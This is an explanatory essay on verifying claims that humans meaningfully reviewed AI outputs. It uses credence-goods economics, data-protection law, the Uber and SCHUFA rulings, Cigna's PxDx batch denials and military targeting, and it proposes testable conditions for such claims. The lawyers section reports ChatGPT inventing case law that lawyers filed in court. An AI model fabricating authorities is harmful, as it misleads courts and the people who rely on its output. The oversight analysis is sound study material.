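# Can claims of meaningful human involvement in AI outputs be verified?

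## What claims of human involvement say and why buyers cannot check them

A claim of human involvement is a statement that a person made, reviewed or decided something that an AI system produced or could have produced. Publishers make such claims about books, companies make them about the reports they sell, and insurers and public agencies make them about decisions to refuse money or care. These claims have become valuable because software can now produce a passable novel, report or refusal letter with nobody involved. They are hard to check because the person relying on them usually sees only the result.

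### Made, reviewed, decided

One claim of human involvement is that a work is human-made. In September 2026, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"), a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien about a migrant's journey from Haiti to Canada, had won the Prix Fnac and was one of sixteen novels on the first list for the Prix Goncourt, France's highest literary award. Social media users ran the text through AI-detection programs, which rated it as probably written with AI help. The Goncourt academy dropped the book on 25 September, according to Murua's *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy* (2026), which adds that the prize is worth about ten euros but can raise a winner's sales by hundreds of thousands. Orélien denied using AI. A New York Times report, excerpted in Repeating Islands' *On Thélyson Orélien* (2026), gives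 his French publisher's account that he began the novel in 2017 and finished a draft in 2019, years before generative AI programs were on sale. The detectors gave conflicting results, as 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026) reported, and both of his publishers stood by him. A 2019 draft with a trustworthy date might settle much of the dispute, but the printed book can't show how it was written.

A human-reviewed output is one that software may have produced but a person checked. Books by People, a British start-up that certifies books as human-written, makes such a claim about its own assessments. It looks at the author's statement, the manuscript's revision history and other records of the writing, and it uses specialised analysis software alongside human reviewers, according to *買書還要驗明正身？* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report by the Taiwanese news agency 中央社. Its stamp therefore rests partly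 on software output that people have reviewed. A reader in a bookshop cannot know how long the reviewers spent checking that output or whether they have ever disagreed with the software.

The claim with the most at stake is that a person made the decision. Since 1 January 2026, a pilot programme called WISeR has required patients in six American states to get advance approval for more than a dozen procedures under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Private technology companies handle the requests, and the government invited them to use AI. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the programme's rules require a human clinician to review every denial. The rule uses the word "review", but a patient will naturally take it to mean that a clinician, not software, made the decision.

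The contractors' pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim", although a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Between January and March, the agency that runs Medicare wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The public learned of those letters only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) finds widespread delays and denials and reports of harm to patients in an earlier batch of records. None of this proves that clinicians skipped their reviews, but it does show how little a patient whose request was denied could have found out.

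### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists sort the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only afterwards. His 1974 paper, *Advertising as Information*, gave the style of a dress as an example of the first and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of the second. Buyers have some power over sellers in both cases, because they can leave without buying a dress that looks nothing like its advertisement, or switch brands if they dislike the tuna. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. The threat to buy elsewhere puts little pressure on sellers of these goods, since buyers never find out when the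 quality is poor.

Economists have used "credence good" in two senses, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, take care to separate. In one sense, the buyer doesn't know what she needs. A driver can tell whether her car runs after the repair, but not whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, open with a piece of everyday advice for this situation: ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part shows that the mechanic really did replace something, and a customer who knows about cars can inspect it to see whether the replacement was necessary. (When sellers of such services cheat is a question about incentives, for which economists have both a model and a large experiment.)

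In the other sense, the buyer knows what she wants but can't see whether she got it, because the difference lies in how somebody made the product. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give the examples of organic food, low-emission electricity and tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. A can of tuna can thus have both an experience quality, its taste, and a credence quality, what happened to the dolphins. Credence qualities of this kind are process attributes, which concern how a product was made and may leave no trace in it, and this lack of a trace has also made organic fraud possible.

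Human involvement, like organic farming, is mostly a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot verify it even after they receive the product. A reader wants a book that a person wrote, and a patient wants a clinician to have read the file. Both know what they want, but they may receive exactly the same words whether or not it happened. The certifier Books by People makes the same comparison with organic farming in its slogan, *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*.

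The fit is imperfect because a patient can't say how much review a case needs, just as a car owner can't say how much repair a car needs. A glance may be enough for a duplicate bill and far too little for a rare disease. The result can also reflect the quality of the review, since a badly reviewed denial is more likely to be overturned on appeal. But an appeal tests only the decision. A careful doctor sometimes gets a hard case wrong, and a doctor who approves everything unread is right whenever the machine is, so the outcome of one case is weak evidence of how anyone reached it. A review leaves no evidence comparable to the old part from a car repair unless somebody designs it to.

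### An insurer with two ways to review

The difficulty is easier to measure with a hypothetical insurer whose AI system proposes 100,000 claim denials a year. The company says that a doctor, paid $80 an hour, reviews each one. A genuine review, in which the doctor reads the file, compares it with the policy and reaches a view, takes 6 minutes and costs $8. Rubber-stamping, which here means approving an AI output without examining it enough to notice or correct errors, takes 22.5 seconds and costs $0.50.

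Genuine review takes 10,000 hours of doctors' time a year and costs $800,000, while rubber-stamping takes 625 hours and costs $50,000. Where the AI system was right, the policyholder receives the same letter either way, with the same doctor's name at the bottom.

"A doctor reviews each one" combines three things that a certifier has to keep separate: whether a person acted, whether that person exercised judgement, and whether the judgement changed the result. The rubber-stamping doctor acted, because she opened each case and clicked, and a log of her clicks would contain 100,000 entries. To have exercised judgement, she must also have had the relevant facts, enough time to weigh them and the freedom to disagree, and she must have used them.

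A single case can't show whether the reviewing doctor changes any outcomes. Suppose the AI system is right about 95 denials in every 100. An honest reviewer will uphold those 95, and so would someone who approved every denial without reading it, so only the other five give her a chance to make a visible difference. Upholding one denial is therefore almost no evidence either way, though overturning none in 100,000 cases would be strong grounds for suspicion. A reasonable rate of overturned denials doesn't prove judgement either, because a doctor could reverse a few at random to look busy.

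The same questions apply to authorship. 中央社 contrasts a novelist who writes every chapter and uses AI to find typos with one who has AI generate most of the text and then edits it lightly. "A person worked on this" and "AI was used" are true of both books, but the books differ in how much came from the author's own choices.

### The trouble with "human in the loop"

Companies often cover all three questions with one phrase, "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase mostly hides what people do. They coin the title term by analogy with greenwashing, to mean language that presents a system as favorably as possible while leaving out the uncomfortable facts. One definition they quote requires only human input "at some level", which the insurer's 22.5-second click would satisfy.

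Part of their case is that the loop metaphor fits poorly. In early work on remotely controlled machines, sensors sent information to an operator, who sent instructions back to the machine. When an insurer sends a policyholder a denial, nothing routinely comes back. The everyday meaning of the phrase adds to the confusion, because keeping a colleague "in the loop" means informing her, usually without expecting her to do anything. A doctor who only receives a copy of every denial is in the loop in that sense but has no control over any of them.

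Wilson and colleagues also point out that the law can give companies a reason to be vague about human involvement. Some protections in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation cover only decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company that can point to a person somewhere in the process may escape them. The UK's data-protection regulator insists that human input be "meaningful", but Wilson and colleagues criticise suppliers and researchers for rarely explaining how to achieve this.

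A survey of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of humans and AI performed worse, on the whole, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them reduced performance on decision tasks and improved it on creative tasks, and it tended to reduce performance where the AI was already better than the human. Even at an honest insurer, a doctor can exercise real judgement and still make results worse, so proof that a review took place does not show that it helped.

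*Humanwashing* critiques language and doesn't measure how often the phrase misleads anyone. To find out, it proposes surveys and workplace observation, including counts of how often people override the AI. It concludes with a rule of thumb that a decision system in which the human has no evident effect is probably a case of humanwashing. That rule seems right when applied to a whole year of the insurer's denials, but too hasty when applied to a single denial.

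### Why the empty version spreads

The phrase fits the $8 review and the $0.50 review equally well, which is enough to start the process that *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes using the example of used cars. Sellers know whether a car is good or a "lemon" and buyers don't, so both kinds sell at one price, and at that price owners of good cars prefer to keep them. In the paper's simple model, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and an owner sells only if the price is at least equal to the car's quality. At any price *p* up to 2, the cars on offer therefore have an average quality of *p*/2. Buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality, so the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of *p* to them, and they refuse. No car is sold at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Likewise, if customers cannot tell honest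 review from empty review, both earn the same price, so an insurer that pays for the honest kind is $7.50 worse off on every case, and the cheaper kind spreads.

Akerlof's buyers know the average quality of what is on sale, but policyholders may not know even that. Honest insurers are at a disadvantage whether or not policyholders suspect rubber-stamping. If policyholders do suspect it, they will discount every insurer's claim, including the true ones. Otherwise, they will go on paying for reviews that never happen, and the market will look healthy.

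Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that counteract the problem. Guarantees and brand names depend on customers eventually noticing poor quality and then claiming a refund or shopping elsewhere, which buyers of a credence good can't do. Licensing helps a little more. A medical licence shows that the insurer's doctor is competent to review a claim, but not that she spent six minutes on this one. The remaining option is for somebody to look at the process on the buyer's behalf.

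### Who stands behind the claim

The weakest arrangement is self-declaration, a claim backed only by the word of the party making it. The scheme described in the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* is close to this. The Guild, an American writers' association, provides the mark, but the author certifies that a human wrote the book. The Guild's name may discourage an author from lying, but it doesn't mean that the Guild has examined the drafts.

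In third-party certification, a body separate from the seller and the buyer checks the claim. Books by People has set out to do this, and publishers apply for each title they want certified. Five publishers had joined by October 2026 and expected the first stamped books before the end of the year.

In accreditation, an outside body approves the certifiers and supervises their work. Other kinds of official approval are easy to mistake for accreditation. The UK Intellectual Property Office approved the Books by People mark and the rules for using it when it registered the mark. But, as 中央社 points out, the office does not inspect individual books or guarantee that they are free of AI, so the checking is still left to Books by People.

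The insurer's statement about its doctors is so far a self-declaration. The insurer could hire an outside auditor to certify the reviews, and a regulator could approve the auditors, re-examine some of their work and withdraw approval from careless ones. But policyholders cannot watch the audit any more than they can watch the review, so the auditor's certificate is also a credence good. Like the doctor, an auditor can save money by signing without looking.

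## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

An auditor can certify that "a doctor reviews each one" with little risk, because the insurer has never specified what would make the claim false. Suppose a former employee leaks a log showing that a doctor approved 160 denials in an hour. The insurer can answer that the doctor is experienced, that the cases were simple and that a quick look is still a review. To make the claim testable, the insurer must commit in advance to conditions that an outsider with access to its records could show it had failed to meet. Lawmakers have faced the same problem, since several laws now depend on whether a person took a meaningful part in a decision.

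### How the laws word it

In 1978 France barred its courts from basing a decision solely on automated processing if the decision involved assessing human behaviour. A similar rule is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions for the article to apply: an organisation has made a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and the person concerned faces legal or comparably serious consequences. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. EU regulators' guidelines, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, interpret "solely" to mean without meaningful human involvement, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee approves every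 score. *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's commentary on a Dutch case, adds that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must work from all the relevant data.

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when the relevant parts of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. A decision there is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act leaves most of the explanation of "meaningful" to the regulator. It also makes it less important whether a decision counts as solely automated. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Act replaced a general prohibition, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive regime that has safeguards. A British company can therefore often automate openly where it once had a reason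 to pretend that a person decided. Health insurers have less of that freedom, because tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that use health data.

The closest thing to a testable definition of meaningful human involvement is in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data-protection regulator. Under the guidance, the reviewer should step in before the decision takes effect, have the discretion and authority to alter it, consider the data behind it, and have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. Designing the system or entering its data does not count as meaningful involvement. The criteria apply to every decision about a person, so ad hoc spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part.

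The draft's example of acceptable involvement is a human-resources manager who issues a lateness warning after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system. The review is a given in the example, but an outsider would need to establish that it took place.

These criteria are still provisional. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, but *AdTech 3.0* (Information Commission, 2026), published by the ICO's successor on 13 November, still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decisions in July 2025, but according to Rijo the duties don't begin until 1 January 2027, so companies have yet to defend a claim of human involvement under them.

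The EU's AI Act also addresses the reviewer's state of mind. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) discusses a draft of the Act's Article 14, under which the person overseeing a high-risk system should be aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Researchers call this tendency automation bias, in which people accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. But certifying that a reviewer is aware of the bias is weak evidence of meaningful involvement, because a company could produce a training certificate for a doctor who went on to approve everything.

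Article 50(4) of the same Act exempts AI-generated text from a labelling duty if a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A publisher can show who is responsible by printing a name, but it faces the same problem as the insurer when it comes to the review.

### What judges wanted to see

The best-known test of such a claim is the case of four drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software flagged suspicious behaviour, specialist staff then investigated, and two of them had to agree before an account was closed. It also said that internal protocols required staff to look at facts beyond the software's signal. According to the law firm De Clercq, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found "meaningful human intervention".

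On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati report that Uber had not explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. Uber's messages to the drivers were also too general to identify what they had done. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the ruling adds that the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which staff had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, describes the ruling as rejecting Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

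Uber won on the remaining driver because it had interviewed him before the deactivation, which made real human intervention plausible enough for the court.

The two courts heard much the same description of Uber's procedure. The lower court accepted that the procedure, as described, would be meaningful, but the appeal judges wanted evidence that somebody had followed it. A certifier who reads an insurer's review manual and interviews its managers is in the lower court's position. The interview in the fourth file was better evidence, partly because someone outside Uber was present and could have denied that it took place. The ruling establishes only that Uber could not show that anyone had examined the other three files, not that nobody had. A company that wants a certificate should expect to bear the same burden of proof.

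A companion ruling against Ola, another ride-hailing company, dealt with drivers' access to information, including their "fraud probability scores". According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, Ola had to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. That information could help drivers expose a false claim of human involvement.

The Dutch data-protection authority later fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, describes the authority's finding as a "complete absence of human intervention" in suspensions over suspected fraud and deactivations over low ratings. Uber has appealed. Sterling,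 in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes a spokesperson who said Uber's policies include human reviews.

Human involvement is harder to locate when two companies share a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered the role of SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA could argue that it only calculated a number, since the bank refused the loan. The court held that the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges as observing that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and as worrying that companies could circumvent Article 22 if the score were treated as mere preparation.

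On this reasoning, the insurer could not escape by buying its proposals from a software supplier and having its own doctors sign them. But a certifier should be careful about using the "almost all cases" observation, because an honest doctor will also agree with an accurate system in almost all cases.

### Seven conditions

Researchers have been as vague as companies about human involvement. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and found that human oversight was a recurring weakness. Researchers refer to it without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. The following checklist for the insurer is based on those three questions and the laws and rulings above.

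| Condition | Evidence that would refute it | Do the laws require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: a particular doctor did the review | The named doctor was on leave that day, or denies having seen the file | Not expressly; the ICO draft calls for a record of how the human took part |
| Information seen: the doctor read the file and the policy | The doctor never opened the file, or the screen showed only the AI's summary | Yes, in the ICO draft |
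| Time: the doctor had long enough to weigh the case | The claimed reviews add up to more hours than the doctors worked | Only that review come before the decision takes effect; the draft sets no minimum |
| Competence: the doctor understood the medicine and the system | The doctor lacked relevant expertise, or knew nothing about how the system fails | Yes; the ICO draft stresses understanding of the system |
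| Authority: the doctor could overrule the AI | Reversals needed a manager's consent, or cost the doctor a bonus | Yes, in the ICO draft |
| Independence: the doctor did not simply adopt the AI's suggestion | Doctors accept suggestions that the file plainly contradicts | Not as a separate test; the draft AI Act asked for awareness of over-reliance |
| Effect: reviews change some outcomes | Doctors reverse nothing in a year that contained many wrong proposals | The ICO draft calls for actual impact on the outcome |

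Some of these conditions are hard to test. Cases differ too much for a single minimum review time, so the insurer should promise an average and explain the very short reviews. A competent reviewer needs to know both medicine and the kinds of errors the AI system makes, but a medical licence is evidence only of the first. An experienced cardiologist may not know that the system misreads scanned letters.

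Independence is the hardest to define. A sensible doctor will give weight to advice from a system that is right 95 times in 100, so independence can't require ignoring the AI. To test for independence, an auditor could show the same files to two groups of doctors and reverse the AI's suggestion for one group. Suppose doctors deny 90 percent of the files when the AI recommends denial and 40 percent when it recommends payment. The suggestion is clearly influencing their decisions, but some influence is reasonable in doubtful cases. In files where the medical evidence clearly supports one decision, such influence is strong evidence against independence, so the auditor should give those files most of the weight.

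Passing all seven tests would still not prove that anyone exercised judgement, since a doctor can open a file and leave it on the screen for six minutes without reading it. But the checklist gives an outsider seven separate ways to catch a false claim, and faking all of them consistently is more work than faking a log of clicks.

### Checking an answer and choosing the question

"Review" also covers two different kinds of work. Frederickson's *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis* examines how people use AI to collect and compare medical studies. In verification, a reviewer checks an output against a target somebody has already specified, such as whether the AI copied a figure correctly or whether a study meets a written entry criterion. In judgement, the reviewer chooses the target or the trade-off. For example, whether to keep a borderline study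 depends on whether it would be worse to miss a relevant study or to include an irrelevant one, and checking can't settle that. Frederickson's analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure how often people confuse the two, but the distinction applies well to insurance.

If a policy excludes cosmetic surgery and the surgeon's invoice is for a facelift, the doctor verifies that the exclusion applies. If the policy covers treatment that is "medically necessary", the doctor may have to judge how much pain justifies an operation, and how to weigh the harm of a wrongful refusal against the cost of a needless procedure. Verification has a right answer, so an auditor can count mistakes. Two competent doctors may defensibly disagree on a judgement, so the auditor needs the doctor's reasons and the rule the doctor applied.

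It also matters who made the judgement. A manager might set the AI system to propose denial whenever it estimates at least a 60 percent chance that a treatment is unnecessary, and doctors might only verify that the estimate reaches 60 percent. The manager would then have chosen how many patients to refuse wrongly, and "a doctor decides" would be false even if every doctor spent six minutes on the task. The ICO draft similarly distinguishes software that applies a decision a human has already made, such as a shop's choice of which payment cards to accept, from a system that evaluates a person, which makes a decision of its own.

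### What the human is there for

The purpose of the claim determines which conditions matter most. If a doctor reviews denials to make them more accurate, the doctor's competence, information and independence matter far more than the doctor's name. If the purpose is accountability, identity and authority matter most, because a patient who wants an explanation has to find someone who could have decided otherwise. A medical director who signs a batch of denials after a brief look may catch few errors but still be the right person to answer for the decisions.

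A doctor could satisfy all seven conditions on the checklist without ever hearing from the patient. When a company relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, Article 22 gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. A claim that human involvement respects the patient therefore needs an eighth condition, that the patient had a chance to speak before the insurer decided. Patients can refute the claim by testifying that nobody asked them.

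The order of importance changes again when the concern is authenticity. A reader who wants a human-written novel wants to know whose choices shaped it, so identity and independence matter. Competence does not, because a bad novel that a person wrote quickly is still human-made.

### Certifying results instead

Given these difficulties, a certifier could ignore the doctors' involvement and certify the accuracy of the denials instead. An insurer could promise that at most 2% of its denials are wrong, and independent doctors could check by rereading a random sample of 1,000 files each year. At $8 a file, this would cost $8,000, compared with $800,000 for reviewing every file. The insurer could meet the target with better software, more doctors or both. The proposal is a serious one, particularly since certifying the review process could oblige the insurer to pay for reviews that make its decisions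 worse.

The proposal works best for verification. Where doctors must judge what is medically necessary, the auditor has no set of correct answers to check against, so the "error rate" measures disagreement with whichever doctors reread the files. Chaturvedi and colleagues also point out that a system that passes inspection one day may behave differently after an update, so last year's error rate may describe software that the insurer no longer uses. And an average can hide the fact that the system refuses nearly all patients with a particular rare disease.

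A deeper objection is that some people are owed a process whatever its results. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, distinguishes a legitimate outcome from a legitimate procedure and holds that a correct decision can still be unjust if the process was unfair. An Italian court ruled similarly in 2019, after software for the education ministry had sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. As Biber recounts, the Administrative Court of Lazio held that even perfect software could never fully replace an inquiry by a human being. The court stated this as a principle of public administration, not as a finding about accuracy, so someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to accept it. A private insurer might also say that it owes its customers only correct payments.

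The insurer can give that answer only if it changes its advertising. A company that wants to be judged on results can publish its error rate and make no claim about doctors. But if it tells patients that a doctor reviews each denial, a low error rate cannot make that statement true. Results are still worth certifying alongside the process wherever the purpose includes accuracy.

### The insurer's claim, rewritten

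A version of the insurer's claim that an outsider could find false might read:

> Before we send any denial, a doctor we can name reads the patient's file and the relevant policy terms, considers anything the patient has sent us, and decides whether to pay. The doctor has expertise in the relevant field and has passed a test on our AI system's known errors. The doctor records a decision and a reason before seeing the system's recommendation, and can approve payment without anyone's consent or any loss of pay. Reviews take six minutes on average. Each year we publish the share of proposed denials that our doctors reversed, and an outside auditor checks 300 randomly chosen denials against every part of this statement.

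The insurer that spends 22.5 seconds on each case could safely publish the original sentence, but to publish this version it would have to account for 10,000 hours of doctors' time, having paid for 625.

Because the statement covers "any denial", a single unread file refutes it. An insurer may prefer to promise that at least 99 denials in 100 meet the conditions, and the sample of 300 is large enough to test that promise. If 1 denial in 100 broke the conditions, the chance of finding no violations in the sample would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the true violation rate is below 1 in 100, although a rate just under that would still leave almost 1,000 patients a year without a proper review.

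Hiding the system's recommendation on the screen doesn't keep it from the doctors, because they see only cases in which the system has proposed a denial. The insurer could mix in 20,000 claims that the system would have paid. Doctors would then be less certain of the recommendation, but five files in six would still be proposed denials, and the annual cost of review would rise from $800,000 to $960,000. An insurer that doesn't want to pay the difference can delete the promise about the recommendation and make a weaker claim that is true.

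## How human review turns into a formality

The hypothetical insurer can send out a denial under a doctor's name after any of three failures. Software may have added the signature without any doctor opening the case. A doctor may have opened it and approved the denial without examining it, as in the 22.5-second review. Or a doctor may have read the whole file but been unable to tell that the AI system was wrong, or known it was wrong but had no power to overrule it. Each failure needs a different remedy. A log of opened files would show that no doctor opened the case, but not that a doctor opened it without reading it. Extra time would do little for a doctor who doesn't know how the system fails. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organisations can keep human review in name while reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it.

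### Cigna's batches

In 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, refused to pay the $350 bill. In a letter signed by one of its medical directors, the company said the test was not "medically necessary". In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the same director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

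Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compared the procedure and diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for particular illnesses, and flagged any pair not on the list. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50. Over two months in 2022, according to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Even that average may overstate the time they spent reviewing claims, since a doctor could approve 50 denials with one click without looking at any of them.

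The figures came from an internal Cigna spreadsheet. Each month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, and one director had denied 121,000 in two months. At six minutes each, those reviews would have taken 12,100 hours, but January and February contain only 1,416. Former Cigna doctors confirmed to the reporters that the numbers were denials. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed them. A certifier can compare caseloads with available hours in the same way without a leak, if the insurer has to hand over its records.

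Appeals would probably not have revealed any of this. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Van Terheyden did appeal, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that Van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. This was a bad reason, because he could hardly have documented one without the test. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. By then at least two Cigna doctors had signed the refusal, and only one had given a reason.

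ProPublica reported in May 2023 that a congressional committee was questioning Cigna. In its letter, the committee cited a reversal rate of about 80 percent for appeals in another group of Cigna denials. It suggested that, if PxDx denials were similar, patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that rate may not apply to denials that nobody appealed. If patients appealed 5 percent of denials and won 80 percent of those appeals, Cigna would reverse 4 denials in 100, and nobody would know how many of the 95 unappealed denials were wrong.

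Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx existed to speed up payment of routine claims. After patients sued, the company said in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

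The accounts differ on whether the review failed and, if so, how. Muney says nobody looked at the claims, while the former doctors say they clicked without examining them. Even on Cigna's account, the doctors worked from much the same codes and policy that the software had already compared, so they could catch a matching error but had little chance of discovering that an unusual patient needed the test.

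### What the court has decided so far

The lawsuit, filed in California in July 2023, has not settled the facts. On 31 March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss, a stage at which a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The patients said their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors were the ones using the system. The judge held that the plans' plain language did not permit an arrangement in which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also let a claim proceed under a California law that permits only a physician or another competent, licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that, at 1.2 seconds a case, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

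Other parts of the ruling favoured Cigna. The judge dismissed the patients' direct claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six plaintiffs dropped out because they couldn't show that PxDx had handled their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three patients had no such letters, and they had no evidence to rebut this. They could not see the process themselves, and only Cigna's records could show whether their claims had gone through it.

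Another plaintiff left the case in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and two remained. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. More than three years after the report, no court has found that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds, or any other length of time, on each claim.

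### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

A lawyer who signs a court filing takes responsibility for its contents, including the cases it cites. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an early entry in Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, lawyers in New York filed case law that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023, the court imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that two of the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had consciously avoided learning the truth.

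Damien Charlotin, profiled in Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions worldwide as of late December 2025, about 90 percent of them written that year. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal-data company Vaquill. Lawyers were involved in 587 of the American cases, and most of the rest concerned people representing themselves. Vaquill counted 4 American cases involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from the first nine months or so of 2026.

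These figures count decisions, including some that ended in a warning. They don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. The database also omits lawyers who checked nothing but happened to receive genuine citations, even though they failed in the same way as the lawyers in *Mata*.

Failures of human review were far easier to expose in court filings than at Cigna. Anyone with access to a law library can check whether a cited case exists, and opposing lawyers are paid to find weaknesses. In one New York case, they found the false citations, and the judge ordered the lawyer responsible to pay them nearly $39,000, as Law360 reports in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Most claims of human involvement have neither an obvious error to check nor an opponent with a reason to look for one. An author who suspects that AI wrote a peer review of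 her paper can't look it up to confirm this, and the machine-learning conference ICML has used a hidden test to check on its reviewers.

A Delaware case shows how a signature can come from someone who never had a chance to check the work. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. His signature was poor evidence that he had read the cases, even though it made him responsible for the brief.

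### A claim that outsiders cannot test

Human review is even harder for outsiders to check in military targeting than it was in the cases of Cigna and the lawyers. During the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

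Maven reportedly ran Claude, an Anthropic AI model. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Both can be true, but a supplier that doesn't know whether its model was involved can't know whether anyone examined the model's output.

The pace of the strikes also doesn't show whether people reviewed the targets carefully or rubber-stamped them. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but with a hundred officers on duty at all times, one officer could have spent more than two hours on each target. They might also have reviewed some targets before the war began. An outsider would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, when they did so and what they saw. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so "a human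 makes the final decision" could still describe careful review or any of the three failures.

### When the reviewer does look

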